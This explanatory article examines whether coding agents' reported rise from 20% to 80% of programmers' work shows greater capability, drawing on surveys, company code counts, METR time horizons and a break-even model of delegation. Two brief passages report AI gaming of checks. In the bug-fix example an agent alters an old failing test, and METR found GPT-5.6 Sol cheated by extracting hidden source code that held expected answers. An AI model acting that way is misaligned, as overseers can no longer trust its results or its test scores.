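# Delegation to coding agents as a measure of AI capability

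## Coding agents and the claim that their share of the work went from 20% to 80%

Coding agents are AI systems that read, write, run and correct software over many steps, while a person sets the task and reviews the result. Programmers had used AI for years before agents became common, mostly to finish lines of code they had already begun. Over the winter of 2025–26, several well-known programmers reported that they now gave most of their coding to agents instead of doing it by hand. They usually put the agents' share of their work at 20% before the change and 80% after, and people soon cited these figures as measures of the agents' ability. Whether the fourfold increase shows that agents became much better at coding depends on what the percentages count and why programmers delegate.

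### Models, harnesses and agents

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text, including code, but cannot open files or run programs on its own. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the ordinary software around the model that makes this possible. It supplies instructions, some form of memory and a set of tools, and runs a loop in which it executes the commands in the model's output and feeds the results back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said, "It's no longer just about the model. It's about the harness." Companies often change both at once, as OpenAI did when it updated the Codex harness alongside its GPT-6 Astra model, so an improvement in an agent does not necessarily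 come from a better model.

A small bug shows the difference between using AI and delegating to it. Suppose the export button on a company's sales page produces a spreadsheet with the last row missing.

With autocomplete, the developer clicks the button to see the fault, searches the code for the function that builds the file, and finds a loop that stops one step too early. She deletes the end of the line, and when she starts to retype it, the tool shows a guess at the rest in grey. She presses a key to accept it, runs the project's tests and saves the change. The tool has saved her some typing, but she found the fault and decided what the correct behaviour was. The developer Obie Fernandez, quoted in Willison (2025), describes this sort of completion as leaving you "fully in the driver's seat".

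With an agent, the developer types one sentence asking it to fix an export that leaves out the last row and to add a test. The harness passes the sentence to the model with a description of the available tools. The model first outputs a command to search the project for the word "export". The harness runs the search and appends the results, and the model then outputs a command to open a file. A few rounds later, the model produces a corrected loop and a new test. The harness runs all the tests, and an old one fails because its author had written the wrong number of rows into it. The model then changes the old test. The process ends with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it joins the project. The developer has to read it and decide whether the old test was wrong or the agent changed a test that had caught a real error.

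That second way of working is delegation, which means giving an agent a task to carry out rather than accepting its suggestions while doing the task oneself. It becomes full delegation if she merges the change after at most a glance. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* describes the same shift from "pairing" with AI to handing it whole tasks, with Codex working alone for up to 30 minutes and returning a complete pull request.

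### What Karpathy and Brockman said

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, gave the best-known figure in a post of 26 January 2026. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, by addyo, reproduces his account. He wrote that in November 2025 he did about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and left the other 20% to agents, but that in December he was doing "80% agent coding and 20% edits+touchups". He counted autocomplete as manual coding, so the percentages measure delegation to agents rather than AI use in general. They are rough estimates of his own habits, and his wording doesn't specify whether they refer to hours, lines or tasks.

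Karpathy's post got much of its force from an apparent change of mind, though his earlier and later remarks were partly about different things. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* contrasted the post with an October 2025 interview in which he said of agents that "they just don't work". In the transcript Patel published, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he was talking at that moment about an agent as something like an employee or intern one might hire. A minute earlier he had called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these tools, pointed out at the time that Karpathy's definition of an agent differed from his own.

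In a later post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December". This is hard to reconcile with his having used them daily for a fifth of his coding, unless "work" means something like "can be left alone with a whole task". His example fits that reading. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he described a video-analysis dashboard in plain English and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. He estimated that the same project would have taken him a weekend three months before. He was not describing full delegation, however. In the January post he advised anyone whose code matters to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they make the conceptual errors of a hasty junior developer, build on wrong assumptions without checking them,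 and write a thousand lines where a hundred would do.

Karpathy attributed the change mainly to the models, which he thought had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". addyo also credited written specifications, connections to other software and better working habits, and suspected that the change applies more to new or personal projects than to old codebases. If so, Karpathy's experience may not carry over to organizations with old codebases, such as banks.

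Brockman used the figures of 20% and 80% for December 2025 to describe both the share of tasks that models could do and the share of code that coding tools wrote. When Kantrowitz asked him what had happened that month, he answered that new models had gone from "being able to do like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". On 20 April, the date that Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* gives for its conference, he told startup founders that agentic coding tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" over the course of December, according to the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). He said this made using the tools the main thing a developer does, where they had been "kind of a sideshow".

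The first version is about what models can do, and it could be true even if nobody had delegated anything. The second is about who writes the code, and it could be true even if agents handled only the long and tedious parts of a job while their users struggled with the rest. Inferring capability from delegation requires two separate facts, with the second serving as evidence for the first. Brockman treats them as a single fact, gives no data for either, and does not say whose tasks or code he means by "your".

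A third version of the claim comes from The Next Web, whose headline, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*, turns Brockman's remark into a statistic about OpenAI. In the passage of the talk where the figure occurs, he is advising founders on how to build and does not mention OpenAI's own code. When he commented on OpenAI's code on Farnam Street's podcast, he gave no figure, saying "it's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI. The Next Web did acknowledge that its number could mean either that AI writes 80% of the lines or that AI plays some part in 80% of the work.

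Karpathy's and Brockman's accounts should not be counted as independent evidence of a jump in December. Karpathy's post had been public for more than two months when Brockman spoke, and Brockman may have borrowed a ratio that was already well known in the field. Brockman's best anecdote also describes a change that came in 2026, not in December. One of his systems engineers had got no value from GPT-5 or its successors up to and including GPT-5.3, which came out after December. Then one night the engineer gave the model a design document that he had meant to hand to his team for a week's work, and found the job finished in the morning.

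Some companies have published counts of their own code, which are better evidence that a large shift took place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Benzinga's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. Both companies sell coding tools, though Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

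### Why people look beyond benchmarks

AI capability is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark saturates when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that the differences between them are no larger than random noise. Understanding AI traces this in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and its successors improved only slightly, to 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% with GPT-4.1 a year later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix a reported bug in a real codebase and checks the repair against the project's own tests, also saturated. Anthropic reports that models went from low single digits to saturation in two years.

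METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a measure that was supposed to last longer. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, began from the complaint that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear" and proposed to express an AI's ability in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It runs the agent on the same tasks, then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

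p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here *a* reflects how strong the agent is, and *b* reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which p(t) is one half, or log t = a/b.

A two-hour time horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It does not measure how long the agent can run unattended, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is also an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the code, so a two-hour task is one that a recent hire could do in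 two hours, and someone who knew the project would need less time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Even this measure ran into its ceiling within about a year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, relates, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released ten weeks earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66, since the suite contained few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above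 16 hours were unreliable. Its finding, as Anthropic quotes it, was a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. (Anthropic writes that the model "could work for" that long, which is the very misreading METR warns against.)

A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. It was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

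By then a usage figure had an obvious appeal, because nobody has to write new tasks for it and it comes from the messy projects that tests leave out. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. But a share also cannot exceed 100%, and some people are already there. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said around the time of Karpathy's post that "pretty much 100%" of his team's code came from it.

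The tests have improved somewhat. METR published a revised suite on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), who relays a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The case for usage figures now rests more on doubt about whether success at tidy, checkable tasks carries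 over to a developer's ordinary week, since the tests once again provide some information about the best models.

### From delegation to capability

In its simplest form, the argument is that developers delegate a larger share of their work to agents than they used to, and they delegate a task when they expect the agent to do it well enough, so agents can do more than they used to.

The conclusion is about capability, which is what an agent can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone asks it to. The decision to delegate depends more directly on usefulness, which is how much better off the user is after accounting for the effort of instructing the agent and checking its work. The developer could fix the missing row by hand in, say, 20 minutes. Describing the problem to an agent takes her 3 minutes, and because the spreadsheet goes to the auditors, she spends another 25 checking the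 result. The agent is capable of the repair, but using it takes her 8 minutes longer. If a better way of comparing the old and new spreadsheets cuts the check to 5 minutes, delegating saves her 12 minutes and she starts to do it every time. Her delegation share then rises even though the agent has not changed.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI "always had the best numbers" on programming competitions but had fallen behind on usability, because its models had never been exposed to messy, real codebases. He also thinks there is an "overhang" between what models can do and how people use them, because users are rather slow to revise their idea of what AI can do. If he is right, part of any rise in delegation comes from people starting to use abilities the models already had.

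Heavy use also doesn't imply a high opinion of the agent. Luu writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that an agent will do things that would get a human fired immediately, and jokes that the natural response is to "spin up a thousand agents" to do more of it. Luu has nonetheless used AI heavily since November 2025.

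## What a delegation share counts

People who quote a delegation share often leave out what it is a share of. During 2026, developers, survey firms and chief executives have put AI's share of the code anywhere from a quarter or less to nearly all of it. Some of that spread is real, because developers' habits differ widely, but much of it comes from asking people different questions and measuring the same work in different units.

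### Use, involvement, delegation and full delegation

It is easy to ask developers whether they use AI at all, and nearly all of them now say yes. According to *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a report by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. The 90% includes both developers who ask an agent one question a week and developers who no longer type any code themselves.

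It is more useful to ask how much of the work involves AI. A task counts if AI played any part in it. If the developer with the faulty export button asks an agent where the spreadsheet code is and then fixes the loop herself, the repair involves AI but she has not delegated it. Delegated work is a narrower category, and fully delegated work, which nobody checks closely, is narrower still.

A survey that asks only who wrote the code cannot show how carefully people reviewed it, and the evidence on checking is limited. Sonar, which sells software that checks code, reported in its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) that 48% of developers completely agreed that they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it. That is a percentage of developers, and it does not show how much code the others commit unchecked. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed workers in general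 and found that they used 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions. But light editing does not imply full delegation, because a person can spend an hour checking a result and change nothing.

People may also report either how much work they delegate or how much they think they could delegate. Brockman's two versions of the 20% to 80% claim differ in this way. A developer might believe that an agent could handle half her tasks and still do most of them herself, because she enjoys them or has never tried delegating them. The amount she delegates is a habit that depends on much more than her opinion of the agent, which is all she gives when she estimates what she could delegate.

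### One week, several shares

Suppose a developer has ten tasks in a week, which together would take her 40 hours to do by hand. She gives eight of them to agents. Those eight would have taken her an hour each, and together they come to 4,500 lines of code. She does the other two herself. They take 16 hours each and come to 500 lines in total, because she spends most of the time working out what to write.

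| | Tasks | Hours by hand | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 8 | 8 | 4,500 |
| Developer | 2 | 32 | 500 |
| Agents' share | 80% | 20% | 90% |

All three percentages are correct. If she merges two of the agents' tasks unread, her full delegation share is 20% by tasks and 5% by hours. So she could truthfully tell a colleague both that agents do 80% of her work and that she hands over 5% of it without checking.

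The hours in the table are the time the work would have taken by hand, which differs from the time she spends. If instructing the agents and checking their work takes her 15 minutes per task, she works 34 hours that week and spends only two of them, or 6%, on delegated tasks. The share by lines also depends on how concisely the agents write code. If they had solved the same eight problems in half as much code, their share would have fallen from 90% to 82%.

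The choice of unit also affects how large a change appears. Suppose that a few months later she can give an agent one of the 16-hour tasks as well. Her share by tasks rises only from 80% to 90%, while her share by hours triples, from 20% to 60%. The 16-hour task matters for judging what agents can do, but it barely changes the share by tasks. Hours by hand are the best of the three units for measuring capability, but someone has to estimate them because the developer never worked them. Software can count lines automatically, which is probably why companies tend to report lines.

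### Why JetBrains' averages add up to 112%

JetBrains came close to asking about delegation itself. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that the company surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers in May–July 2026 about their work code from the previous month. Respondents gave separate percentages for code "fully generated by AI agents", code they had written with some AI assistance, and code they had written without any. JetBrains set quotas by region and reweighted the answers, partly so that its own customers would not dominate. The averages were about 47% for agents, 38% for assisted writing and 27% for manual writing, which add up to 112%.

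For each kind of code, the developers chose a band, such as 1%–20% or 81%–99%, or exactly 0% or 100%, and JetBrains replaced each band with its midpoint. The resulting shares may not add up to 100%. If agents write 90% of a developer's code, and she writes 6% with assistance and 4% alone, her recorded shares are 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which add up to 111%. True shares of 40%, 40% and 20% become 30.5%, 30.5% and 10.5%, which add up to 71.5%.

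JetBrains also kept some inconsistent answers. It discarded a response only if the lower ends of its three bands added up to more than 150%, or the upper ends to less than 80%. A developer could therefore choose 81%–99% for agents and 41%–60% for assisted code and stay in the sample, even though those shares add up to at least 122%.

Most of the excess seems to come from people who mix the two ways of working. Among the three groups in the JetBrains survey, the averages add up to about 105% for "agentic coders" (31% of developers), about 110% for "manual coders" (23%) and 120% for "AI-assisted coders" (47%). The survey's wording may be part of the reason. If an agent writes a function and the developer rewrites half of it, she could reasonably count it as agent-written or as assisted, and some people may have counted such code twice. Scaling the averages to add up to 100% gives roughly 42%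 for agents, 34% for assisted writing and 24% for manual writing. That does not correct the individual answers, but it suggests reading the 47% reported for agents as "somewhere in the forties".

The average also describes few developers. About 22% said that agents generated more than 80% of their code, so developers whose experience resembled Karpathy's were still a minority in mid-2026. The proportion was between 32% and 35% in China, Japan and South Korea, and around 16% in Europe and the UK. It was 42% among developers who mainly used Codex and 32% among those who mainly used Claude Code. JetBrains suspects that Codex attracts more advanced users, who want its larger usage quotas. Developers working mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript reported that agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code, while those working in C and C++ reported writing 38% by hand.

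None of these figures measures full delegation. "Fully generated" describes how the code was produced, and JetBrains did not ask how closely the developer then read it.

### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

In its *Claude at Work Survey* in August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers to estimate "what percentage of your work currently involves Claude", and the average was 59%. But when Anthropic asked what percentage "you could currently fully delegate to Claude", more than half chose the lowest band, 0–20%.

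The same people answered both questions, so the gap cannot come from a difference in samples. Much of the 59% was work in which Claude helped and a person stayed closely involved. Some of it produced no code, since 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code. Debugging was the most common daily use, at 55%, and 37% used Claude daily to implement new features. The survey covered ordinary chat as well as agents, so the 59% measures Claude's involvement in work and is too broad to serve as a delegation share.

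The full-delegation figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that some respondents took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others allowed light oversight. The lowest band starts at zero, so someone who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as someone who could delegate a fifth of their work. Respondents also reported how much they could delegate, not how much they had merged without reading.

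About half the respondents answered posts on the company's internal chat, and the rest came from 207 people whom the researchers messaged directly, so the sample was not random. The survey was not anonymous either, since the form began by asking for names. Anthropic acknowledges that keen users may have been more likely to reply, and that employees may have rated the company's product too favorably. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were Anthropic's best models at the time, so the percentages themselves are well out of date. The gap between the two answers still shows how far a change of wording can move a percentage.

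Anthropic also interviewed 53 of the respondents about what they delegated. They tended to hand over work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of a project, or didn't need to be high quality, such as throwaway research code. One was happy to use Claude wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another probably would not use it for a task of less than ten minutes. A third interviewee knew so much about the team's code that explaining it to Claude took longer than doing the job. Boredom also influenced what people delegated. Respondents said they would not have enjoyed 44% of their Claude-assisted work, and one interviewee used Claude less the more exciting the task was.

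The engineers mostly kept design and strategy for themselves, along with decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organization. Design produces few lines of code per hour, so engineers who divide their work this way will probably have a higher delegation share by lines than by hours, like the developer in the example. They were delegating more kinds of work over time. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Others worried that if they stopped writing code they would lose the ability to check it. A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would notice.

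To supplement the survey, Anthropic analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a transcript grew from 9.8 to 21.2 over those six months, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Implementing new features rose from 14% of use to 37%, and design or planning from 1% to 10%. Anthropic's estimate of average task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. People were evidently giving Claude longer stretches of work. But Anthropic sampled each period in proportion, so the percentages show how the mix of uses changed and cannot show whether the amount of delegated work grew.

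Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was work that, in the form's words, "no one would have done" without Claude. Their examples included interactive dashboards, extra documentation and experiments that would not have been worth running by hand. Small repairs that people would normally put off made up 8.6% of the Claude Code tasks.

Such work inflates a delegation share without replacing anything a person used to do. If both averages apply to every respondent, new work made up about 16% of everything the respondents did (27% of 59%). Excluding it from both the assisted work and the total lowers Claude's involvement from 59% to about 51%. In an extreme case, a developer could keep doing her usual ten tasks by hand while an agent built ten small tools that nobody had needed before, and her delegation share by tasks would rise from zero to 50%.

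### What people think AI could do

Anthropic (2026) put a hypothetical question to a much larger group. In a survey launched in April, it asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, with five bands running from "almost none" to "nearly all". It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their recent sessions, leaving out anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 30% of these people worked in computing and mathematics and 23% in management, so most were not developers.

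The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* gives the results by band. About 33% of respondents thought AI could do between 30% and 60% of their tasks, another 14% chose 60% to 90%, and around 4% chose the top band. The "half of Claude users" in the headline is the sum of these three groups, 51%. But the 30% to 60% band includes people who thought AI could do only a third of their tasks, so the share who thought it could do at least half could be anywhere from 18% to 51%.

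The respondents' figures were systematically higher than Anthropic's earlier estimates of the share of each occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. Anthropic suggests this is because nobody does every task in an occupation and the survey reached people who use AI more than most. That could explain the gap without Brockman's "overhang" of unused ability.

Opinions also varied with the person's job and experience. People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. People who delegated more whole tasks to Claude put it higher. They may have learned what AI could do by delegating, or delegated because they already thought well of it. Anthropic considers both explanations but cannot distinguish between them.

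### Lines, characters and tokens

Company records don't rely on people's estimates of their own habits, but someone still has to decide what to count. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, more than 80%, is the share of lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers its own count conservative because its system for attributing lines has gaps and because ordinary programs automatically generated some of the remaining lines. If Claude wrote 80 lines in a hundred, such programs 8 and people 12, Claude's share would be 87% with the automatically generated lines excluded.

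The choice of denominator matters far more at Google. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over four weeks in March 2025, the company's autocomplete wrote 28.7% of code if the total includes text that engineers copied and pasted, and 70.6% if it does not. The first figure leaves out pastes of whole files and any paste of 1,000 characters or more. Together, the percentages imply that, of every hundred characters counted, about 29 came from accepted suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

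Neither percentage measures delegation, and such a percentage can rise even if the model doesn't improve. Tabachnyk and colleagues increased the fraction by 41% in relative terms by reusing earlier suggestions, so more suggestions appeared in time for a fast typist to accept.

The better-known figure of 75% comes from Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (April 2026), which describes that share of all new code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Google does not give a unit or say whether autocomplete counts. It adds that it is "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", which suggests that at least some of the 75% came from older tools. The mention of approval implies that engineers had not fully delegated the code, although approving code can mean reading it closely or just clicking a button.

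OpenAI instead measures Codex's share of output tokens, the fragments of words in which a model produces text. In June, *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that Codex accounted for more than 85% of the average employee's output tokens and 99.8% of the whole company's. The two figures differ because heavy users count for more in the company-wide total. If an engineer generates a million tokens with Codex and a thousand with ChatGPT, and a lawyer generates a thousand with each, their individual Codex shares average about 75%, but Codex accounts for 99.8% of their combined tokens.

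Both of OpenAI's percentages exclude work done without AI. A recruiter who made one Codex request a week and did everything else without AI would have a Codex share of 100%. The figures show that OpenAI's staff have moved from chatbots to agents, but not how much of the company's work the agents do.

### Which figures can be compared

The Sonar and JetBrains figures can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025 and put AI's share of the code at 42%, and JetBrains put the agents' share at 47% the following summer. But Sonar asked about committed code that was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". The nearest equivalent in JetBrains' survey is agent-written and assisted code together, which is 85% before scaling and about 76% after it. Even that comparison is rough, because Sonar included only people who had used AI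 at work in the past year. In the overview on the survey's web page, Sonar (2026) doesn't mention that the figure includes assisted code, and writes only that AI "accounts for 42% of committed code".

The developer Sacha Greif runs the State of Web Dev AI survey, which asks "What proportion of the code you produce is AI-generated?" Greif's *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (2026) gives this year's average as 54%, while the survey's own article, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), gives 56%. The question doesn't mention autocomplete or agents, so developers had to decide for themselves what "AI-generated" meant. The 7,258 respondents were volunteers, and the article warns that a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use it. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026), published in April, found that most teams used AI for a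 quarter of their code or less. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in use, because LeadDev found large organizations more cautious than startups.

Comparisons within a single series are safer if its method stayed the same. Two more series are useful for such comparisons. DX, which studies developer productivity, tracks the share of merged code that AI wrote. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) gives an earlier figure for Google's autocomplete. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the starting point for Google's company-wide claim.

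| Series | Change | How far the figures are comparable |
|---|---|---|
| DX, merged code | 22% to 27.4% in one quarter | Same method both times |
| Chandra and Tabachnyk; Tabachnyk and colleagues, autocomplete | 50% in 2024 to 70.6% in March 2025 | Both leave out pasted text; neither measures delegation |
| Anthropic, merged lines | Low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Useful for the direction; attribution has gaps |
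| OpenAI, average employee's tokens | Under 10% through August 2025 to over 85% in June 2026 | Shows a move from chat to agents |
| Greif, AI-generated code | 28% in 2025 to 54% in 2026 | Two surveys, with volunteers each time |
| Semafor; Google, all new code | 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 | Unknown, since Google gives no unit |
| Anthropic, work involving Claude | 28% to 59% over a year | Staff recalled the earlier figure |
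| Sonar, generated or assisted code | 6% in 2023, 42% in 2025, 65% in 2027 | One survey; the rest is memory and forecast |

Sonar's series is the least like a historical record, though it looks the most like one, because all its figures come from October 2025. Developers said then what their share was, what it had been and what they expected it to become. Anthropic's staff also recalled their use of Claude from 12 months earlier, and Anthropic cautions that memory may have distorted those answers.

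Google's reported AI share of code depends on the measure used. In June 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI was completing 50% of code characters, but the company-wide series puts AI's share for that year at 25%. Engineers' use of AI presumably had not halved, so the company-wide figure must count something else. It may include pasted text in the total, but Google has not published a definition that would settle this.

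Even the simplest series, on whether developers use AI at all, has a break between 2025 and 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* draws on a yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Until 2025, Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and stopped asking whether respondents were professional developers. A change between those two years could come from the different wording or sample as easily as from a change in AI use.

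DX's figures are most relevant to the claim that agents went from 20% to 80% of the work over the winter, because they seem to cover the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. AI's share of merged code rose by 5.4 percentage points between those quarters. DX had expected a larger rise, given the reputation of that November and December. The fourth-quarter average already includes December, so the comparison would understate any sudden jump that month. The rise is also an average across developers, so it could hide a few who went from 20% to 80% among many who hardly changed. Still, DX's numbers are very hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase among developers in general that winter.

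## Whether more delegation implies a more capable agent

If a company measures its delegation share the same way every quarter and the share doubles, its developers are handing over more work. They could be doing so for several reasons besides better agents. Inferring from the figure that the agents have improved requires an assumption about how developers decide what to delegate.

### The argument in premises

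Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers choose freely which tasks to delegate, and they delegate a task when they expect to come out ahead.
2. They judge accurately how often the agent will succeed.
3. Their tasks stay the same, and so do the costs of delegating them.
4. So if they delegate a larger share of their work than before, the agent has become more reliable.

More delegation implies a more reliable agent if the work and the costs have not changed and developers are neither under orders to delegate nor mistaken about the agent. Under those conditions, only higher reliability can make a task worth delegating that wasn't before. But "more reliable" describes only the model and harness together, on the tasks these developers have.

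The main attraction of this argument, as of usage figures in general, is that the tasks come from actual work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes one of the more realistic tests, which OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average, but each comes with full instructions and the necessary files. The paper acknowledges that in real life people often have to work out what the task is first. A developer who delegates has to do that too, so her decision depends partly on how well the agent handles the instructions she would actually write.

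If an agent fails at a task, the user who delegated it loses her own time, so her choices are better evidence than a favorable survey answer. The share of work she delegates also doesn't depend on a fixed test that agents could outgrow, although it can't exceed 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues avoid a ceiling by measuring how often graders prefer a model's work to a human expert's, because a stronger model could later replace the expert in the comparison. But grading a single comparison took their experts more than an hour, while a company can collect a delegation share with little effort.

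### When delegating saves time

A simple rule connects the share to the agent's reliability. Let *H* be the hours a task takes by hand, *a* the hours the developer spends instructing the agent and checking its work, and *p* the probability that the agent succeeds. This *a* is unrelated to the *a* in METR's curve. If the agent fails, the developer notices and does the task by hand.

Without the agent, the task costs her *H* hours. With it, she spends *a* hours every time and another *H* hours whenever the agent fails, which comes to *a* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average. Delegating is cheaper when

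*a* + (1 − *p*)*H* < *H*, or *p* > *a*/*H*.

The ratio *a*/*H* is therefore the task's break-even reliability. Above it, delegating saves *pH* − *a* hours on average.

The missing spreadsheet row took 20 minutes by hand and 28 to delegate, so the break-even reliability was 1.4, and even a perfect agent would not have been worth using. With the quicker check, the break-even reliability fell to 0.4.

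Ethan Mollick uses the same three quantities in *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing). He takes his numbers from GDPval: seven hours for an expert to do a task, an hour to check the AI's version, and a 72% chance that the best OpenAI models of the time would match or beat the expert. He concludes that trying the AI on every such task, and redoing the failures by hand, would save an average of three hours per task. With *a* = 1, the formula gives about four hours (0.72 × 7 − 1), so his figure fits if writing the instructions takes roughly another hour. The 72% only roughly approximates *p*, because a client may accept work that an expert would have done better.

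Developers often try again when an agent fails. Retrying increases the savings but does not change the success rate at which delegation breaks even. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a developer who retries until one succeeds spends *a*/*p* hours on average, which is less than *H* exactly when *p* > *a*/*H*. In practice, attempts are not independent. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the two-hour tasks, and retrying would not have helped on those.

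### Why the share can jump when reliability creeps up

Suppose a developer has many tasks of equal length, and an agent is equally reliable on all of them. For 20% of the tasks, the break-even reliability is 0.3 because the results are easy to check. It is 0.6 for another 60% and 0.8 for the remaining 20%.

When *p* is 0.5, she delegates only the easy-to-check tasks. Each saves her 20% of the time it would have taken by hand (0.5 − 0.3), and since they make up a fifth of her work, she saves 4% overall. When *p* rises to 0.7, she delegates the middle group as well. The easy-to-check tasks now save 40% each, or 8% of her total time, and the middle group saves 10% each, or another 6% of the total. Her delegation share rises from 20% to 80%, while the time she saves rises from 4% to 14%, or from 1.6 to 5.6 hours in a 40-hour week.

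| Reliability (*p*) | Delegation share | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.59 | 20% | 5.8% |
| 0.61 | 80% | 6.8% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 14% |
| 0.79 | 80% | 21.2% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 37% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 42% |

The whole jump in delegation happens as the agent's reliability, *p*, passes 0.6. An improvement from 0.59 to 0.61 would produce the same jump as one from 0.31 to 0.79. Even an observer who knew the cost of every task could conclude only that reliability rose from somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

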